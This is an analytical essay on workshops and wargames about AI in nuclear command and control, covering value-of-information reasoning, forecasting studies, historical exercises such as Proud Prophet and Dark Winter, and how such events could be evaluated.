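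| Choice | If the tool is sound (70%) | If the tool is brittle (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Restrict it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn which it is, then choose | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Allowing the tool has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23, and restricting it has a value of 0, so a government without further information should restrict it. If the government could first learn for certain whether the tool was sound or brittle, it would allow a sound one and restrict a brittle one, for an expected value of 7. Perfect information about the tool's brittleness is therefore worth 7 to this decision, and less complete information can't be worth more.

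In this example, learning that the tool is unsafe would change nothing, because the government would have restricted it anyway. The secret is valuable only because it might show that the tool is safe to use.

Real tests make mistakes, which quickly reduces their value. Suppose a classified test gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of tool. Out of 100 tools, it would pass 63 sound ones and 3 brittle ones. Allowing every tool that passes would gain 630 and lose 300, an average net gain of 3.3 per tool tested. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time would pass 56 sound tools and 6 brittle ones, gaining 560 and losing 600. The government would then do better to restrict even the tools that pass, so the test is worth nothing. With these figures, the test must be right more than about 81 per cent of the time to affect the decision.

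A good workshop can reduce the value of the secret by finding another option. Suppose someone proposes allowing the tool only if crews confirm every alert with a separate sensor, and that this yields 8 if the tool is sound and 1 if it is brittle, for an expected value of 5.9. With perfect knowledge, the government could drop the confirmation for a sound tool, which would raise the average to 7.3. The secret is now worth only the difference, 1.4. If confirmation yielded 12 and 1, it would be the best choice for both kinds of tool, and the secret would be worth nothing.

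Some real proposals may be of this last kind. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever somebody has used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure seems sensible whether the AI is good or bad, so people could recommend it without knowing the AI's error rate. But if leaders distrust machines as much as the players in BOUNDAR(ies) did, a label might make them ignore a sound assessment, and disclosure would no longer be best in both cases. Researchers can study that possibility without secrets.

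The same reasoning applies to intelligence about rivals. The main question about China at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting was whether anything China did with AI should much affect the American analysis of AI in NC3. If not, even a complete picture of Chinese automation would add little to that analysis, although it might be vital for interpreting a Chinese alert.

### Do people with secrets judge better?

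The Good Judgment Project was Tetlock's team in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. In November 2013, the journalist David Ignatius wrote in *The Washington Post* that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The claim has since become a standard argument against deferring to people with security clearances.

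The best evidence for it comes from a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' prediction market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In the market, which ran on a classified network, analysts used points to trade shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as the group's probability.

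That percentage compares two ways of combining forecasts as well as two groups of people. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, explains that the project's method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 per cent. This can help because people who each say 70 per cent often have different reasons, which together justify more confidence than any one of them has. The project's researchers chose this method after seeing how it had performed, although several others came within 2 per cent of it.

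The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group used its own market, but the average volunteer did notably worse than the intelligence community. This is why technicalities and colleagues call the 30 per cent claim a misconception. They first wrote that superforecasters beat the analysts, but changed this after readers pointed out that the winning method also used forecasts from ordinary volunteers.

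Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agree that nobody has directly compared superforecasters with the analysts, but they offer an indirect comparison. The project's winning method beat the analysts one year, and a market of superforecasters did about as well as that method the next. This is reasonable evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts, but it assumes that the method's advantage would have been the same in both years. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published the claim, so it can't have come from the full results.

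The closest comparison, between a classified market and an unclassified one, suggests that access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage, but it doesn't show that secrets are useless. The analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble. A classified market also has fewer traders to correct a bad price. Analysts may also misuse secret information, since experiments have found that people give information more weight when they think it is secret.

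Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018) comes closer to testing how additional inside information affects the same person's forecasts. It used 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, each reflecting the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies. Five other experienced analysts, among the few people allowed to see all the reports, gave their own probability estimates before and after reading them. On average, reading the reports did not make their estimates more accurate.

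Stastny and Lehner also found that the classified market beat the reports, but this result is less secure. The reports expressed likelihood in words, which five readers had to convert into numbers. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019), a commentary, shows that these numbers closely followed the readers' own opinions. Those opinions, which each reader formed alone before reading the reports, were about as accurate as the market, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against the market's 0.188.

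Mandel also gives a better score, 0.150, for the readers' opinions after reading, but an error in the data probably produced it, so it isn't good evidence that the reports helped. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.357, and Mandel's table has 0.355. The scores could come that close to the limit only if nearly all the readers' forecasts had been 0 or 100 per cent.

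All these forecasts were about events that somebody could later confirm, usually from news agencies. Outsiders follow the same news, so they start with much of the relevant information. Nobody has compared volunteers with cleared engineers on whether a secret warning system would withstand a given attack, but the volunteers would almost certainly do worse. The evidence is a good reason not to defer to officials about what a foreign government will do next, but it has little bearing on the first row of the table of questions.

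Intelligence agencies could have settled more of this question themselves by checking how accurate their estimates were. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that American agencies did not do this systematically, and argued that the agencies could.

### What fifteen academics found in a library

In 1951 the CIA paid outsiders to find out how much they could learn about America's military strength from public sources. William Langer, head of its Office of National Estimates, wanted to know what Soviet leaders could easily learn about the United States. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had joined Langer's office and later ran it, describes the trial in *The Yale Report*. Another Yale historian, William Dunham, recruited 15 researchers from history, biology, chemistry, classics, English, mathematics and physics. They worked through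 the summer using only unclassified printed material and produced 627 pages in 99 person-weeks.

The group identified 251 army units and their locations, and gave the performance of Navy and Air Force aircraft. It also correctly named the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as secret. Most of the material came from official releases, and much less came from newspapers and magazines.

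Kent told the CIA's director that the report was probably about 90 per cent correct, a guess he made after a quick look at its conclusions. Within weeks President Truman told reporters that 95 per cent of "our secret information" had appeared in newspapers and magazines. His figure has no better basis than Kent's, and he did not realise that officials had released most of the information themselves.

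The Yale group did much worse on the most closely guarded number, the size of the nuclear stockpile. Its physicist estimated between 600 and 2,400 bombs and favoured about 1,500. The actual figure for 1951 was 438, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), so even his lowest estimate was too high. An official who knew the true number later told Kent that the mistake was avoidable. The physicist had missed published clues in a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring and in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. A more expert reader could have worked out the figure from public sources, but the physicist had no way to tell that his estimate was wrong.

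The importance of the error would have depended on the decision. A Soviet planner using the Yale estimate would have been right about whether the Americans had enough bombs for 50 cities, but wrong about whether they had enough for 1,000.

In the second half of the trial, outside specialists were to write an imaginary Soviet estimate of American intentions. The CIA struggled to find anyone willing to do it, and the result was so disappointing that Kent's office filed the paper without circulating it. The specialists had the Yale group's full account of American forces, so a lack of facts about those forces was probably not the main problem.

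### A game with the real war plans

Proud Prophet, a game the Pentagon ran in June 1983, had almost everything an open workshop lacks. Paul Bracken of Yale describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The players used actual American war plans. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part without most of the other players knowing. The game ended in a nuclear exchange that would have killed about half a billion people straight away.

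According to Bracken, the players discovered that several fashionable strategies were irresponsible or beyond what American forces could carry out. Outsiders could have called these strategies irresponsible, but without seeing the plans they couldn't have shown that the plans and forces failed to support them. Weinberger was also present, so someone who could act on the lesson learned it directly.

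However, the real American plans did not show how Soviet leaders would respond to them. The people who played the Soviet side had to rely on what Americans believed about Moscow, and some of those beliefs were wrong. A declassified official review found that American intelligence in 1983 and 1984 gave too little weight to evidence that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Soviet forces changed their posture around Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, by Jones, Blanton and Harper, highlights the review's finding that the American general who kept the situation from escalating acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

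Rautenbach writes that Proud Prophet contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled, but offers no evidence for this. Bracken makes a similar claim more strongly. The policy before the game did assume some control. In May 1982, President Reagan signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict" (quoted in *Protracted Nuclear War*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Reagan's tone towards Moscow also softened noticeably in early 1984.

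The timing doesn't prove that the game led to Reagan's softer tone. He had already said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address in April 1982, a month before signing the directive and 14 months before the game. Between the game and the change in tone, he also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. The Able Archer exercise also took place in those months.

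The United States also did not abandon the idea of limited nuclear war. According to War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, supporters of a much later nuclear policy review argued that the country had successfully included limited nuclear options in earlier plans. Weinberger and Vessey may well have come away more cautious, but the claim that the game changed policy needs better evidence, such as a memo that cites it as a reason for rewriting the guidance to war planners. The Pentagon has released its own report on the game only with heavy redactions.

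Even if officials did change policy because of Proud Prophet, they may not have been right to. *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (Keay and Peters, 2025) argues that no evidence supports the belief that nuclear war always leads to an uncontrolled exchange. One game that ended in catastrophe can show how escalation might happen, but not that it must. The same point applies to anyone confident that a nuclear war would stay limited. Using real war plans made Proud Prophet more realistic, but it was still one game with one set of players.

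### Passing questions from an open room to a closed one

Open workshops and classified tests complement each other. Shanahan wants senior military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies of AI in and around NC3, with support from experts in technology companies and universities. A workshop could prepare for such a study by listing the assumption behind each piece of advice and the value at which the advice would change. Officials would then have a specific question to investigate.

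For the AI warning tool, that value is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Allowing the tool is better than restricting it only if 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 100 × p, where p is the chance of brittleness, and the two are equal when p is 1/11. The open group can therefore recommend restriction unless a classified test shows that the chance is below 9 per cent. The testers don't have to share the group's politics or agree with its reasoning.

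The group can also vary the unknown figure to see how much depends on it, which is called sensitivity analysis.

| Chance that the tool is brittle | Expected value of allowing it | Better choice | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Allow | 1 |
| 5% | 4.5 | Allow | 5 |
| 9.1% | 0 | Either | 9.1 |
| 30% | −23 | Restrict | 7 |
| 60% | −56 | Restrict | 4 |
| 90% | −89 | Restrict | 1 |

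Two experts who put the chance at 30 and 90 per cent should give the same advice, even though they disagree strongly about the tool. Two who put it at 5 and 30 per cent are closer together but should give opposite advice, so a classified test should focus on settling their disagreement. Knowing the answer is most valuable when the two choices are equally good.

Varying figures that aren't secret is also useful. If a brittle tool would lose 1,000 instead of 100, no one should allow the tool unless the chance of brittleness is below 1 per cent. How bad a nuclear false alarm would be is partly a matter of judgement, so people without clearances are entitled to an opinion on it. That judgement can affect the choice as much as the secret does.

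Sensitivity analysis fails when the true value lies outside the range the group considers. The Yale physicist could have tested every stockpile from 600 to 2,400 bombs without reaching the actual number, 438. Outsiders may also leave out something they don't know exists, such as a backup that catches the tool's errors or a second program that repeats them. A reviewer with a security clearance would notice the omission but may not be free to point it out.

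It is easier for a workshop to send questions to officials than for officials to send back results, because announcing that a tool failed a particular test tells an attacker where to look. Officials can instead brief members of Congress who are allowed to hear the details, and publish only whether they have allowed or restricted the tool. The workshop should publish its 9 per cent threshold before the test, so that nobody can quietly choose a more convenient one afterwards.

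Even then, outsiders would have to take a lot on trust. They couldn't check whether the test resembled a real attack, or whether the version that passed is the one now in use. Neither they nor the American testers could repeat the test on Chinese or Russian systems. Information that has already been released can also be withdrawn. In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a private research group in Washington, republished records of the 1983 war scare after *The Washington Post* reported that the State Department had deleted them from its official history.

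## How do discussions become findings, and do they affect policy?

Most people who use a workshop's findings weren't there, so they depend on the organisers, who chose the participants, decided what to write down and published a small part of it. If the participants in the April 2025 workshop split into four groups that each talked for six hours at 130 words a minute, they would have produced about 187,000 words. The three takeaways that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published that December total 86 words.

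### Who was in the room

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) names nine outside speakers and participants in its account of the workshop. Seven were current or former US government employees, including four serving or retired Air Force officers. The other two were Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist at the University of Montreal, and Kathryn Harris of Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. IST names nobody from a Chinese or Russian institution, but it leaves about 50 participants unnamed, so the whole group may have been more varied.

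Americans can say a good deal about how American crews would treat a new warning system, but less about what Chinese and Russian commanders fear. The answer to one question on the handout, how AI-driven targeting influences deterrence, depends on those fears. Another question was how to gain military advantage while reducing risk, and a Chinese participant would probably have asked whose advantage that meant.

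Organizers have practical reasons to leave such people out. An American officer with a security clearance would say less with a Chinese officer at the table, and the Chinese officer might only repeat his government's position. IST could have avoided both problems by giving the same handout to a separate group in Beijing and comparing the answers.

Other organisers bring American and Chinese experts together. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two participants published proposals, which The Straits Times described. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed barring AI from attacking such systems on its own. The two limits are nearly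 the same, and neither government has endorsed them. Still, a group made up only of Americans could not have shown that a Chinese expert would propose such a limit.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, and Oleg Shakirov, who studies Russian policy, in a working group for its second phase. They joined after IST had published the takeaways, and as independent scholars they can't speak for their countries' nuclear forces. The names IST has published also include no junior officers, who would be the ones watching the screens.

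A workshop's agenda can exclude views as effectively as its choice of participants can. Mishra and Reiner left artificial general intelligence out of the participants' primer to keep the workshop focused on specialised tools. Bengio has often warned about AI that outperforms people at most tasks, but any participant who shared that worry had no agenda question under which to raise it.

### From a remark to a takeaway

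The table below follows the remark that the invented officer made about false alarms, from the discussion to a published report.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| An officer's remark to her group | After two false alarms, crews would wait for radar before waking the president, so a faster system would save no time |
| The note-taker's line | Crews may not trust AI warnings after false alarms |
| The group's summary for the full workshop | Lack of trust could slow the use of AI in warning |
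| The published takeaway | Building trust is essential for bringing AI into nuclear command |

Each line is a reasonable summary of the one above it. But the officer described a sensible precaution, and a reader of the takeaway would think the precaution was an obstacle to remove.

Published reports partly show how discussions become findings. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gathered more than 60 people in Washington to discuss what the nuclear age can teach about AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), presents the loss of time in a crisis as a concern that participants raised. The only argument it gives came from one panellist, who said that slow diplomacy between humans can calm a crisis. The report then contrasts such diplomacy with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, without making clear whether the panellist, another participant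 or FAS staff drew the contrast.

FAS is more careful elsewhere in the same report. It mentions a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon but says nobody discussed it at the meeting. It also says that its own staff drew up the five policy options and that individual participants don't necessarily endorse them, so the options can't be read as the judgement of 60 experts.

Rules on attribution limit what readers can check. IST held a workshop on crisis communications in November 2024 under the Chatham House Rule, and cited the rule as its reason for not attributing comments to any person or organisation. Its accounts of the April 2025 workshop mention no such rule, but don't attribute the takeaways to anyone either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is the final report of a series that more than 300 people attended, and it names the 64 who agreed to be acknowledged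 publicly.

Such rules make it easier for officials to speak, but readers can't tell whether "participants noted" means 40 people or three colleagues from one company. Organisers could fix much of this by reporting counts, which the rules allow as long as no one's identity is revealed. For example, they could report that 11 of 14 engineers and 5 of 20 officials agreed with a statement, and merge any category so small that it would identify someone.

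Comparing several accounts of one event also helps. The December takeaways from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) call for transparency without mentioning its drawbacks. IST's *2025 Annual Report* lists governance that would "balance transparency with operational security" among the subjects raised at the workshop. Someone there may therefore have objected that openness can help an adversary, as players in BOUNDAR(ies) did in 2023, and the objection may have been left out of the shorter takeaways.

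### Rank, confidence and what to do about them

Notes can record only what people are willing to say aloud. In the 1950s the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave problems to American bomber crews, who were less likely to accept a right answer from a gunner than from the pilot. Confidence can have the same effect as rank. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff reported in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2009 that dominant members of student teams gained influence partly because they spoke up more, and so seemed more competent than they were. When the teams solved maths problems, their final answer was the first one anyone suggested 94 per cent of the time.

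Two senior defence figures and Harris spoke at a dinner before IST's workshop, and Kehler and Bengio gave introductory remarks at the workshop itself. IST writes that the dinner speeches laid foundations for the scenario discussions. The speeches probably helped newcomers, but they also meant that many participants knew what several prominent people thought before answering any questions.

Senior people can change the exercise itself. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) describes a retired three-star officer who redesigned a wargame while leading a team in it. The game's director didn't stop the redesign, which seriously damaged the results for the game's sponsor, a serving four-star officer. Downes-Martin advises directors to meet senior players early, use their good ideas then, and recruit them only if they agree to play the game as designed. If someone orders a change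 anyway, the director should record in the report who ordered it and how it affected the results.

The simplest remedy for group pressure is to have people write down their answers before anyone speaks. This preserves the gunner's answer even if the pilot later wins the argument. If participants write their answers again after the discussion, the organisers can see how many changed their minds and in which direction. If each round of writing took three minutes, doing both rounds for all 18 of IST's questions would take 108 minutes, so organisers would have to save this method for the few questions that matter most.

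A survey also collects private answers. From late April to mid-July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security professionals, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for continued pursuit of AI leadership. Unlike a workshop takeaway, a survey result shows how many people hold a view. But respondents can't correct a colleague's technical mistake, as an engineer can at a workshop.

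The Delphi method is designed to let experts exchange arguments without the pressure of a meeting. They answer a question anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND first used it in the 1950s, when they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360.

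The narrower range doesn't show that the experts had moved closer to the truth. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of the studies, however, used students and general-knowledge questions. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. He attributed most of the agreement to participants conforming once they could see where the group stood. Organisers who use Delphi should therefore publish the first round of answers as well as the last.

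Recording dissent preserves a minority view but doesn't make anyone act on it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a classified document that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the same document and turned out to be right. The agencies left this dissent out of the version they published that month, and the United States went to war despite it. Genuine disagreement seems to improve discussion. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups with a real dissenter produced more original ideas than groups where someone only played devil's advocate. There is much less research on whether writing dissent into a report improves later decisions.

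### Four kinds of effect

A workshop can affect policy in four ways. Participants may learn something, people may make contacts they would not otherwise have made, researchers and funders may take up new questions, or a government may change a decision. FAS ended its series with a long list of recommendations to governments, but these have an effect only if somebody follows them.

| Effect | IST's project | FAS's series |
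|---|---|---|
| Learning | Participants' praise, but no published test | Background papers and briefings, but no published test |
| Contacts | Four leading figures from April 2025 joined a committee for the second phase | More than 300 attendees from several fields |
| Research agenda | New funding and four working groups | A final report built on recurring themes |
| Government decision | None known | None known |

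Participants in both projects probably learned something, since engineers and nuclear officers know such different things, but neither organisation has published a comparison of what they knew before and after. IST has also started a programme that takes nuclear policy specialists to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week. Drawing on that trip, Murphy (2026) writes in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers need to understand each other's fields. This supports the case for teaching them, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learned in April 2025.

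The evidence on contacts is better. IST's second phase drew 83 people to a meeting in May 2026, including several who had attended the first workshop. But former generals and senior Pentagon officials often know each other already. The valuable new contacts would be between military staff and engineers from AI companies, and IST hasn't reported how many people from those two groups have worked together since.

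The two projects also share people. Not counting IST's own staff, at least nine of the 64 names on FAS's list also appear on IST's committee or in its working groups. This overlap helps ideas spread, but it also means that a conclusion found in both projects may come from the same people.

The clearest effect is on IST's own research. IST announced new funding from Longview Philanthropy and four working groups, and described the second phase as building on the workshop's findings. Yet two of the groups, on AI's technical development and on norms and governance, closely match the two uncertainties that IST had chosen before the workshop. The group on views from other countries looks more like a response to something missing from the April workshop. The evidence from FAS is weaker because FAS had already planned its series of meetings, so the later ones don't show that earlier ones raised new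 questions.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that either project has changed a government decision, though both have had access to people who could make one. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that IST discussed emerging findings at Strategic Command's annual symposium. Todd Sriver, a member of the project's committee, is a Pentagon official. FAS held six briefings for policymakers and their offices, and Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon contributed to its February 2026 meeting. If Markey proposes new limits on AI in nuclear command, that alone won't show that FAS influenced him, because in April 2023, before the FAS series began, he introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons.

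### Dark Winter and the number ten

Dark Winter, an unclassified smallpox exercise held in June 2001, got officials' attention even though it was built on a doubtful number. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), 12 current and former officials played the National Security Council over two days. The designers assumed that terrorists had infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities. By the thirteenth day of the scenario, the players faced 16,000 cases and had run out of vaccine. Health experts warned them that, at worst, the outbreak could reach 3 million cases and a million deaths.

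That worst case matches the designers' assumption that each patient infects ten others, which turns 3,000 cases into 3 million new ones in the third round of infection. If each patient infected three others, that round would bring 81,000 new cases. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) assumed three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, which presents a model written largely at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They found that quarantine alone could stop an outbreak if the authorities isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day.

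J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, criticised the exercise in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He pointed out that smallpox patients had rarely infected more than two or three people. They weren't infectious until they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to get out of bed. He called the assumption that nobody would isolate the sick effectively "totally unrealistic".

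Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby, two of whom had helped design the exercise, explained the figure in a journal article in April 2002. The designers took it from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and the article presents it as an assumption rather than a definitive prediction. That is a reasonable defence of the premise, but players and politicians may still remember the million deaths and forget the assumption.

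Neither ten nor two infections per patient is a good figure for the whole outbreak. According to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, a modelling study put the usual rate at 4 to 6, rising to 10 or 12 in hospitals and in poor, crowded populations. The researchers thought that estimates of around two had overlooked how many people were already immune. If the 4 to 6 rate applies where nobody is immune, it would fall to 3.2 to 4.8 with 20 per cent of Americans immune, as Dark Winter's designers assumed. Ten is defensible for the first round of transmission, before doctors recognise the disease, but much less so for all three rounds. With ten in the first round and four in each of the next two, the worst case falls from 3 million to 480,000.

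Some of the lessons still hold after this correction. State governors and federal officials would still have quarrelled over vaccine and quarantine, and leaders would still have known little about biological attacks. The predicted scale of the vaccine shortage depends much more on the transmission rate. Critics of a high rate may also have overcorrected. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004) argued in *Rethinking Smallpox* that policymakers had not adequately considered what a competent attack could do.

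The exercise's influence on policy is hard to establish. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to it several times, and the government later planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases. Scientific American attributes that plan partly to mock scenarios and mathematical models, but doesn't state that Dark Winter was one of them. By March 2002 the government had also ordered 209 million doses of vaccine, but it had ordered the first 40 million in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, and letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001. The number of people eventually vaccinated was closer to the 40,000 first responders whom Lane wanted to vaccinate than to 10.5 million. As with Proud Prophet, the exercise probably gave some officials a memorable argument, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

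### Playing with the people who decide

Some organisers now take exercises directly to governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers.

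The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a company that the government had publicly backed. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities appeared. It had few safeguards, and its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. The officials had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but almost none over people who had already downloaded the rival.

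Several of the findings follow from this design. Officials discussed how hard it is to act against a national champion because the scenario gave them one, and they discussed open models because one appeared in the second turn. A more informative result is that, without agreed criteria for when cyberattacks amount to a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The organisers could observe this directly, and a government could fix it by agreeing on criteria in advance. The players also had no independent way to judge FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on its developer's account.

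These exercises were about cyberattacks rather than nuclear weapons, but they had an advantage over most workshops on AI and nuclear command because the officials who took part could use anything they learned at work without waiting for a report. Shamir and colleagues describe what the players discussed and which preparations they favoured. Their summary mentions no government that has since adopted any of these, but they released it only in July 2026, so it may be too early to tell.

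### What an evaluation would measure

| Effect | Useful measure | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Answers to the same questions before the workshop and six months after it | Satisfaction ratings |
| Contacts | Pairs of people who met there and have since worked together | Number of attendees |
| Research agenda | Projects that nobody had planned beforehand | Number of reports |
| Government decision | Dated drafts, and interviews with the officials who decided | Briefings and recommendations |

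A test of learning should include questions on which the scenario could mislead people. Dark Winter's players might have scored well on the powers of state governors and badly on how smallpox spreads. Evaluators also need a comparison group, because anyone who works on AI will learn a lot in six months without attending a workshop. Organisers could recruit 120 people, invite a random half to a spring workshop and the rest to an autumn one, and test everyone in summer. With two groups of 60, evaluators could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, according to the formula used earlier for the CSIS games. This design would work for analysts and engineers, but probably not for the few officials whose presence makes the workshop worth holding.

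Sixty participants form 1,770 possible pairs. If each person marked the names they already knew at the start, and a year later the names of people they had since worked with, the organisers would know how many useful contacts they had created. The two lists would take a few minutes to fill in.

A workshop's effect on government decisions is harder to establish, because there is usually only one government to study and many things influence it. An evaluator could compare drafts of a policy from before and after the workshop and look for an idea that first came up there. Officials who didn't attend would be useful to interview, since they have less reason to flatter the organisers. For the RAND Europe exercises, the evaluator could also check whether similar countries that held no exercise adopted crisis thresholds at about the same time. With only three countries on one side of the comparison,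 this could suggest an effect but not prove one.

### Who wants the workshop to have worked

An organiser who reports that a workshop changed nothing may find it harder to get the next grant, and the funder's staff would have to explain why they paid for it. Downes-Martin cites three conditions that investigators have found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce a result precisely. Downes-Martin thinks all three may apply to the bosses, senior players and sponsors of important wargames. Plenty of honest researchers work under the same conditions, so the conditions are a reason to add safeguards but don't imply fraud.

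The organisations in this field disclose their funding, so the connections between them are easy to trace. Longview paid for both phases of IST's project. Two of its staff members, Matthew Gentzel and Maximilian Hoell, are in IST's working groups and on FAS's list of contributors. RAND names Longview among the donors that helped pay for its robot exercise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, funded FAS's series and supported IST's survey. Microsoft gave money to IST in 2025 and sent people to the April workshop. Respondents to IST's survey worried that the government's dependence on AI companies' expertise could let those companies shape the rules that govern them.

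RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, and FAS that the views in its reports are the authors' own. There is no reason to doubt either statement, but a funder can still influence a field by renewing some projects and not others. In its December 2025 announcement, IST reported that the workshop had revealed a need for substantial further work, and thanked Longview for its funding. The need is probably real, given how little anyone knows about AI in NC3, but an organiser would be tempted to report it even if it were not. Rautenbach, who urges governments and funders to invest in wargames and has joined one of IST's working groups, faces a similar temptation.

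Praise from participants is weak evidence for the same reason. In its annual report, IST describes an exercise in July 2025 that was going badly. People from AI companies expected the government side to know how to use the AI tools, and the government side expected the same of the companies. The staff wondered whether they had wasted the opportunity. Afterwards, an unnamed leader from an AI company told them that the event had a "profound influence" on the company's research. Readers can't ask the leader what changed, and participants who found the day useless had less reason to send feedback. The leader's statement may well be true, though, and IST deserves credit for reporting the exercise's problems.

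Funders could reduce these problems by paying an outside evaluator from the start and publishing the results even if they are unfavourable. Downes-Martin recommends that a wargame director's organisation get its money from a source the sponsor doesn't control. Few think tanks can afford that, but a funder could promise the next grant before the evaluation begins, so that an organiser doesn't lose money by reporting a failure.
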